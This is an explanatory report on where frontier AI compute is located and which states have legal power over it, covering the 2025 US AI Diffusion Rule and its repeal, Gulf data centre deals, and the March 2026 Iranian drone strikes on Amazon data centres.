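# Does it matter where AI is built and under which country's law?

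## Who has legal power over an AI system, and where the computing sits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies build these models in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. The chips and the processing they provide are called compute. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and most frontier developers are American, so American law applies to the industry through both its data centres and its companies. Some people argue that the country that controls the data centres can steer how AI turns out. Others reply that the dangers come from the technology and are much the same wherever a company builds it.

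Training an AI model and running it can happen in different countries. Training is the computation that produces the model's weights, the set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Inference is the computation that runs the model to answer requests.

### One model, four states

Suppose a company in China trains a model there and makes it open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. A Malaysian firm downloads them and runs the model in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, on chips designed by the American company Nvidia. A hospital in Brazil pays the firm for access and uses the model to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

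Most parts of this invented case are common in practice. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) counted at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon's cloud service, that offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American-designed chips increasingly fill data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and Chinese models run on those chips.

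Each of the four governments has a different handle on the system.

| Role | In the example | What the government can order | What it cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home state**: where the company that develops the model or operates the data centre has its base | China for the developer, Malaysia for the operator | The company must test, change or withhold its next model, or hand over records | Copies of the weights that others have already downloaded |
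| **Host state**: where the data centre stands | Malaysia | Inspectors enter the site; the operator names its customers or shuts down | Work that customers move to another country |
| **Supplier state**: whose export law governs the chips or the tools that make them | United States | Sellers stop shipping, or ship only on conditions | Chips already in place, except by threatening future supplies |
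| **Market state**: where people use the system or feel its effects | Brazil | The hospital stops using the model; the seller meets local rules or leaves the market | The training, the machines and the staff abroad |

One country can fill several roles. If the firm near Kuala Lumpur were American, the United States would be its home state as well as the supplier of its chips. But the United States shares the supplier's role with other countries, since Nvidia designs the chips in California, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

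The supplier's power now also extends beyond the sale. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which means using chips over the internet without possessing them. The rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips outside China. It seems not to cover the Malaysian firm, because no Chinese company rents anything from that firm. Bresnick and his co-authors treat this kind of arrangement as a paradox that remains despite the rule, since American hardware abroad helps Chinese models find users.

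### Claiming authority and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules for a person, company or thing. International law recognises several grounds for claiming it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies 775 data centre projects outside the United States. It takes its grounds for jurisdiction from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a reference work for American judges and lawyers.

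States most commonly base their legal power over data centres on territory, because a state may regulate conduct inside its borders. Under the same principle, a state may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. On the basis of nationality, it may make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the protective principle, it may apply its laws to foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or the basic workings of its government. The textbook example is forging its currency.

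In the example, Malaysia can rely on territory for the data centre and nationality for the operator. China can rely on nationality for the developer and territory for the training, which took place there. Brazil can rely on territory for the hospital and effects for everyone further up the chain. Any of the four might invoke protection if somebody used the model to attack its power grid. American export law fits these grounds least well, because it still applies to a chip after the sale, when a foreign company holds it on foreign soil. Other governments have at times disputed that reach.

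Several states can have a good claim to the same data centre at once, but a claim alone doesn't give a state control. Richardson and colleagues use "control" to mean powers such as compelling access to data or restricting the use of compute. They say it depends on the state's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A Brazilian judge can order the Malaysian operator to produce its logs, but if the operator has no office, staff or bank account in Brazil, the judge needs Malaysia's help to enforce the order, and Malaysia may refuse.

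The physical location of computing still matters legally. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that small states have as well as large ones. Jurisdiction based on a company's nationality is probably the next most enforceable, because a company has money and people to lose in its home country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American law enforcement can use a warrant to demand data that an American company holds, wherever the server is.

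Ownership and location differ considerably in practice. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries occupy them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions, while activity within the country accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position from companies headquartered there and four from activity within the country. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor location establishes government control by itself.

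### What can move and what cannot

Companies can place training more freely than inference, at least as far as users are concerned, because no user is waiting for a reply while a model trains. A developer can send a training job to another continent and collect the weights weeks later. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed cloud staff, researchers and policy experts in the winter of 2023–24, who said that developers could usually send such work to American sites with little loss of performance. Cloud companies therefore saw no reason to duplicate their biggest clusters around the world. They put inference chips nearer to customers, because moving data costs money and the delay makes a voice assistant irritating if each reply crosses an ocean.

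That evidence is nearly three years old. AI agents now work on a single task for an hour or more, and a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters over that time, so there is probably less reason to run that sort of work near users. Law can also restrict where models are trained. One interviewee pointed to European organisations that need to train large models on data they cannot legally take out of Europe.

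The things needed to build and run AI differ in how easily they can move to another country. A data center building and its grid connection stay where they are. Chips can be shipped, even illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of American export controls. A model's weights are files, so someone can copy them across a border without removing the original, and no government can recall them once a developer has published them. Staff can leave if they want to and another country will admit them. Talented developers already move away from countries that lack AI computing, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

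A government that takes over a data centre is certain to get the building and very likely to get the chips. It may also get a copy of the weights. It will get people who know how to train the next model only if they choose to work for it.

### Where the compute is

The newest country figures are estimates released on 27 October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates use customs records and data on domestic chip production. Customs records can be used to track the chips because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and the chips then have to cross a border.

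The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, puts it at 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. China's share of compute is lower, at 10%, because it relies on weaker chips, which export controls help to explain.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain than it looks. In April 2026, Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, launched in 2023, that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

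Other methods produce similar results for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a dataset of individual machines and put the American share of performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measured electrical capacity instead. It found that the United States had 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity identified worldwide in 2024, or 67%, and that published building plans would raise this share to 73% by 2030. Such plans are often delayed, and counts that rely on public disclosure tend to miss sites in secretive countries.

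Most AI compute is outside the largest data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites a July 2026 count by Epoch AI of more than 60 very large AI data centres, in operation or under construction. They represent about 27% of the compute deployed worldwide, and three of the top 60 are in China. A regulator who watched only these sites would miss much of the inference, though probably less of the frontier training, which needs many chips in one place.

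Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is similar, but it covers a different set of chips, because some of these companies' chips are abroad and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

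### Compute North, South and Desert

National shares show how much compute a country has, but not what its government could do with it. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues investigated this by listing every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres that customers can rent from) of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered. Only 30 of the 39 countries and territories had any of the AI chips they were looking for.

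They sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North**: 17 countries with A100 or H100 chips, the ones suited to training. Apart from China and India, nearly all are rich. These governments could demand an audit of a model's data and code before training starts.
- **Compute South**: 13 countries with nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, adequate for inference. They could decide which models run on their soil but have little say over how developers make them.
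- **Compute Desert**: every other country. People there depend on models that companies both train and run under someone else's law.

The scheme is useful, but the census behind it is crude. It counts regions but not the chips in them, so China ranks ahead of the United States, with 27 AI-equipped regions to 22. It also leaves out Google's own chips and the private clusters that companies build for themselves. An A100 cluster that put a country in the North in 2023 would be of little use for training a frontier model now, so far fewer than 17 states could intervene before such a training run.

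In their follow-up on compute sovereignty, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu widened their census to nine providers, three of them European. They split compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

The answers differ sharply between territory, ownership and chips. A census reported by ITPro found 132 AI-equipped cloud regions in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Only 24 of those countries had hardware for training. American companies operate 87 such regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so at least 61 of them are outside the United States. If sovereignty requires a domestic owner as well as a domestic site, only the United States, China and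 a handful of European countries have it, though the census leaves out small local providers. Nvidia's chips dominate almost everywhere. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Moving up these levels is expensive. France launched a state-backed cloud in 2009 and closed it as a failure in 2020 (Lehdonvirta, 2023, *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*). Its successor relies on Google and Microsoft as partners. Lehdonvirta's working hypothesis is that the biggest cloud companies spread their costs over so many customers that a medium-sized state cannot match them alone.

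### Two views, and three separate questions

People who think location matters argue that few countries have the sites frontier training needs, so a government with such a site on its soil can set conditions before a model exists, or cut off a developer that ignores them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. In remarks carried by the NZ Herald, Lehdonvirta compared future compute producers to oil states, whose hold on a critical resource gave them outsized influence. On the military side, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

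Some people think location matters little because developers in different countries train models on similar chips with similar methods. These developers also face the same unsolved problem of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and moving to another country would not solve it. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would cross borders whichever country the model came from, and stolen or published weights can run anywhere. People who hold this view worry instead about how capable models become, how fast, and how carefully developers test them.

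The two camps often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. One is whether location affects the chance of an accident. It can, if one government requires tests that another would not, or guards its sites better. But if a developer moves from Texas to Ontario and keeps the same staff, methods and deadlines, the move alone does not make its model safer.

A state that hosts AI computing might gain a great deal of power by rationing access, favouring its own army or shutting out a rival, even if this didn't prevent any accidents.

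Location also affects what people can do when an AI system harms them. Suppose the model in the Brazilian hospital ranks a patient too low and the patient dies. The family can sue the hospital in a local court. To recover anything from the operator or the developer, they need a court that will hear the case, a law that gives them a claim, and property that the court can seize. The operator's property may all be in Malaysia and the developer's in China, and the family can't vote in either country.

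## The 2025 US rule to keep AI computing at home

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed where in the world companies could put AI chips. Large American cloud companies could build in most countries without a separate licence for each shipment, as long as they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to start complying.

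### The argument for domestic control

A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, guard it, require a licence for what happens there, and shut it down. It can't do any of these things abroad without help. If a company builds in another country, that country's government gets these powers instead. Nobody knows which of these powers a government will need once AI systems are much more capable, and a finished data centre can't be moved. Supporters of domestic control therefore want frontier training on home soil before the need arises.

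In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the computing clusters companies were then planning should be built in America or in close democratic allies. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, by about the end of the decade, and thought these clusters might produce it. He warned that a Middle Eastern dictatorship hosting them could steal the model weights or seize the machines once the race to superintelligence became close. He thought even an unspoken threat to do so would give the host leverage over the United States.

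Other supporters also worry about theft. The think tank IFP argues that building the most advanced data centres in America lets the government use its intelligence and security agencies to protect them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes such sites as likely targets for China and Russia, which might want to steal a model or sabotage one that an army or a power grid relies on.

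A more qualified version comes from Egan (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Global Compute and National Security*, she argues for keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful compute to partners everywhere else. She doubts that restriction alone can do this, because it alienates allies and encourages other countries to develop their own suppliers.

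Egan also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 of the same chips two years from now. Keeping the largest clusters at home would therefore give a government early access to a dangerous capability and some time to prepare for it, but would not keep the capability at home permanently.

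In June 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, extended the claim from America to democracies in general. They argue that a government can more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk money into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. Host states would also have a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass. They propose a loose coalition with no formal structure, and hope that a clear lead over China would ease the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. But they accept that a host doesn't automatically control the models a foreign company trains there, and that the developers' home states have the first claim on setting the rules.

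That concession matters a great deal for the United States, which is home to most frontier developers and can give them orders wherever their machines are. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote Simeon Gilding, a former head of offensive cyber missions at Australia's signals intelligence agency. His team asked what it could do with China's legal power to direct a company that supplies 5G equipment to foreign networks, and concluded that it could do a great deal without anyone noticing. That power comes from the company's nationality, since the equipment is in other countries.

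Washington already has powers over American companies. Locating the machines on American soil adds the narrower benefit of keeping other governments away from them and having American police and guards protect the site.

### What the rule required

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to its text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials acted because they feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. They also expected large benefits from the same models if vetted users had them.

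BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the groups in detail.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost no restrictions | BIS would normally approve |
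| **2** | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Capped | BIS would normally refuse, but companies from Tier 1 could store their own weights there under security conditions |
| **3** | Countries of concern, including China, Iran and Russia | BIS would normally refuse | BIS would normally refuse |

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. A company's tier depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company was in Tier 3.

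The caps used a measure called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Tom's Hardware, a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its cap. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips didn't count towards the national cap.

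Companies that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user". A company from a Tier 2 country could then buy up to 320,000 H100s if it met conditions on ownership, physical security, supply chains, staff and permitted uses. BIS set these limits so that the resulting clusters would be about a year, or one chip generation, behind what the most advanced models needed.

The control on model weights was new. It covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. That is about a month of computing on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. The law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know about this claim or submit to it.

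The control on model weights exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. A developer that couldn't send its weights to a customer in Brazil could still have published them online. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer and fewer closed models.

### The location shares for a company with one million chips

The rule's location limits applied to companies from Tier 1 countries that became "universal" validated end users, a status designed for the big cloud providers. The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such limits in American export regulations.

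| Location | Limit | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 or more |
| All Tier 1 countries, including the United States | At least 75% | 750,000 or more |
| All other countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 or fewer |
| Any single Tier 2 country | At most 7% | 70,000 or fewer |

The company would need sites in at least four countries to place the full 250,000 chips outside Tier 1, because three countries at 70,000 each make only 210,000. It could put another 250,000 in allied countries such as Canada or Japan, or up to 500,000 there if it put none in Tier 2. A French company with the same status did not have to keep half its chips in America or in France, but the other limits applied to it.

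A company that had reached the 25% limit had to install three chips in Tier 1 for every further chip it installed elsewhere. The limit for a single country was much tighter. According to Egan, the Trump administration agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates, a Tier 2 country, import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under the Biden rule, a single American cloud company would have needed more than seven million chips worldwide to install that many there.

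The rule would have kept the very largest clusters out of Tier 2, at least at first. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by December 2025, well above the 70,000 in the example. But the rule would have let a company put half its compute in an allied country and train a frontier model there, so it would have protected allied territory almost as much as American territory.

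### Why the rule ended and what came after

The Commerce Department announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The head of BIS told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

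Lawyers at Jenner & Block saw several options for the replacement, including a stricter worldwide licensing system, controls aimed at places where smuggling is common, and deals with individual governments. The administration began by signing deals in the Gulf that same month. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

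The Commerce Department sent a draft of a general replacement rule for White House review in late February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, which summarises a Reuters report. American policy is moving towards a worldwide licensing system in which a country might need White House approval to train its own frontier models, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

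The department had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in a press release but never completed the formal steps to repeal it. On 12 May 2026 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

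Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China could apparently buy advanced American chips for about a year, because the licensing requirement that covered them was part of the rule that BIS had stopped enforcing. Quartz (2026) reports one supply-chain source's estimate, given to Reuters, that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way. Nvidia, however, said the department had already told it by letter that such sales needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance confirming the requirement for everyone. The guidance let companies keep using the chips they already had, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

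By contrast, the US eased its policy on direct chip sales to China. In 2025 it granted Nvidia and AMD licences to sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, officials now consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie says this easier treatment appears to depend on first importing the chips into the United States and paying a 25% tariff on them.

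In late 2026, the US government promotes American AI abroad, charges for some sales to China, and restricts Chinese companies that buy or rent chips in other countries. It doesn't enforce any limit on how much of their compute American companies may put abroad.

American companies have nevertheless kept building mostly at home, as the rising American share of new compute suggests. The Diffusion Rule's 50% minimum would probably have changed little for most companies. Its limit on compute in any one foreign country would have mattered more, especially in the Gulf.

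### What decides where companies build

Winter-Levy and the other Carnegie authors built a financial model of what makes a country attractive for a data centre. The model covers ten countries and a hypothetical site that draws 100 megawatts of power, which is large but no longer enough for frontier training. Such a site in the United States would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They used the model to estimate how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

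| Change | Loss over the life of the site |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Paying twice as much for electricity | $441 million |
| Losing state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Projects take an average of about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first for overall value and the United States second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

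The authors call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. The baseline also leaves out the 2026 war in the Gulf, which could easily push the UAE out of first place.

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12–20%. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. Kyrgyzstan would be the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are average.

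Lokshin attributes this to trust and finance. Buyers in rich countries will pay more to keep their work in places whose laws and politics they trust. Lenders also charge more in poor countries. If a local operator's financing costs are ten percentage points higher than a big American cloud company's, each hour of chip time costs about 29 cents more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

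These results support the argument for domestic control in one way, because a company loses little production by keeping compute at home. They also suggest that a government could attach some conditions without driving builders away. A safety review that delayed opening by three months would lower the value of the site in Carnegie's model by less than 2%, while a 5% rise in revenue would raise it by about 8.5%. The model doesn't include such a review, though, and a frontier developer that expected to fall behind a rival would probably consider a three-month delay a much larger loss.

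### Opposition at home

Long delays are the weak point of building at home, and local opposition is making them more likely. According to the Carnegie paper, American developers have moved fast by choosing friendly states and avoiding difficult ones. By mid-2026, legislators had proposed bills to block new data centres even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which had welcomed them before. People object to higher electricity bills, and some fear that AI will take their jobs.

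The opposition has since led to restrictions. Trent (2026), a technology blogger, reports in *The Politicization of AI Datacenters* that New York imposed the first statewide pause on large new data centres and that hundreds of cities and counties adopted moratoriums. In several surveys, most people opposed having a data centre within a few miles of their home.

Analysts disagree about how to respond to public opposition to data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) urges politicians and technology companies to win over the American public. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in Carnegie's *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, also want to rebuild trust at home, but they would add global partnerships. They expect that voters would accept data centres more readily if several countries shared the burden.

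Building abroad also moves the burden to people who had no part in the American debate. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that companies may turn to Latin America as "a more pliant environment". If so, that is probably because residents there have less power to stop a project. Each data center built abroad instead of in the United States gives another government the powers that supporters of domestic control wanted to keep.

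### Which powers the government has used

The federal government has so far used its authority over American data centres mostly to get them built. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared their construction a national security imperative, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than $500 billion has since gone into new ones. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to support electricity grids and large energy projects.

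President Biden had used the same law for safety. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share their safety test results. It also required companies to report where they had very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The Diffusion Rule wouldn't have filled that gap. Its security conditions dealt with theft, smuggling and misuse, and none of the conditions Gibson Dunn describes required anyone to test whether a model behaved safely.

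Federal officials are not publicly known to have halted a training run or closed an American data centre because a model seemed dangerous. When the government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export law and addressed its order to the company, so the location of the servers probably made little difference. State and local governments have stopped data centres far more often, mainly over electricity, water and tax breaks.

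A power can be worth keeping even if nobody has used it yet, and perhaps no model so far has justified a shutdown. But inspection requires trained staff and a legal right of entry, and licensing requires a law. Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to train a frontier model.

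## Gulf data centres and the Iranian strikes of March 2026

In May 2025, the same week the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced agreements to build very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within days Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Until then, American debate about building in the Gulf mostly concerned what the host governments might do with the machines.

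### What the agreements promised and what exists

The main project in the Emirates is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of power. That could equal a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company.

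The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). DW cites a report that the break with China came in 2023, so Washington may have won that concession well before the deal.

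The Trump administration gave the Emirates the same access to top AI chips as European countries, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Sales still need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's maximum is 7% of the 500,000 chips a year in the May agreement.

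Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. The company wants about 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034 and has secured financing for up to 250 megawatts, according to Atalan in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. Nvidia planned to start by supplying 18,000 chips, and CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the eventual number at up to 600,000.

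| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead company** | G42 | Humain |
| **Planned power** | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | About 6 GW by 2034 |
| **Chips under discussion** | Up to 500,000 a year | Up to 600,000 in total |
| **Licences of November 2025** | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |

In December 2026 Khazna, a G42 subsidiary, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, just 4% of the planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only then entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal service. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the whole campus, but the Journal reported in September that the company still hadn't signed a lease.

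Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) puts G42's computing capacity in America at four times its capacity at home in the United Arab Emirates.

### What a host government could do with the site

A senior member of the Emirati government already controls OpenAI's prospective landlord, so the state could put pressure on a tenant without taking the buildings by force. Brookings's August 2026 paper on building frontier data centres overseas notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. It also warns that a host could use American dependence on its data centres as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because moving them would cost so much.

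The Emirates has not publicly threatened anything of the kind. If it did, each move would carry a cost.

| Move | What the host might gain | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the machines | Chips, and perhaps a copy of the weights | Washington stops new chips; the operator locks its software from abroad; engineers leave |
| Demand access by law | Customers' data, or a look inside a model | The operator moves sensitive work to another country |
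| Cut the electricity | Immediate pressure on the operator | The landlord loses rent and other tenants take fright |
| Renegotiate the contract | More money, or more chips for local use | Later phases still need foreign tenants and American licences |

Gulf states have renegotiated with foreign companies before. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages, taking full ownership by 1980. The foreign companies had already found the oil and built the wells, so they had little left to bargain with, a loss of leverage that economists call the obsolescing bargain.

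A data centre gives the host country a weaker position than an oil field does, because the chips lose their value within a few years and only foreign suppliers can replace them. If the Emirati government seized the first 200 megawatts, it would probably never get the other 4,800.

The operator also keeps much of its control remotely. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon's engineers rerouted traffic and rewrote parts of their storage software while the buildings had no power. Engineers could probably shut out a government that had taken over a site in the same way. They could delete weights or withhold their decryption keys, if they acted before anyone made a copy.

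Secret access is harder to prevent. Washington can punish only a theft it detects, so a host that copied a model through an insider without being caught would keep its supply of chips. Brookings lists insiders and foreign intelligence services among the threats to these sites. A contract can require guards and audits, but the host's security service will usually know the site and its staff better than American inspectors do.

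The Emirates also depends on American military protection. American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, and the AI campus is under construction nearby. That protection gives the country a strong reason to keep its agreements with Washington, but it also gave Iran a reason to attack.

### What the drones hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into "availability zones". Each zone is a group of data centres with its own power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Emirati region has three zones.

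On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, AWS reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of these zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day, in updates preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another had struck close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Water from the fire-fighting systems added to the damage.

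Accounts disagree on some details, and AWS is probably the best source on what happened to its own buildings. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, places the Emirati strikes before sunrise. AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates, so RUSI may have taken the American time for local time. RUSI also dates the Bahrain damage to 1 March and attributes it to debris, while AWS's record of the Bahrain failure begins on the morning of 2 March. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three sites as struck and leaves open whether Iran used drones or missiles.

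Two of the three Emirati zones failed at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' backup plans normally assume only one will fail. File storage, databases and rented computers failed or slowed down, and the third zone had trouble too because some of its services relied on the other two. Banks, payment services, delivery apps and ride-hailing companies across the Gulf had outages of more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

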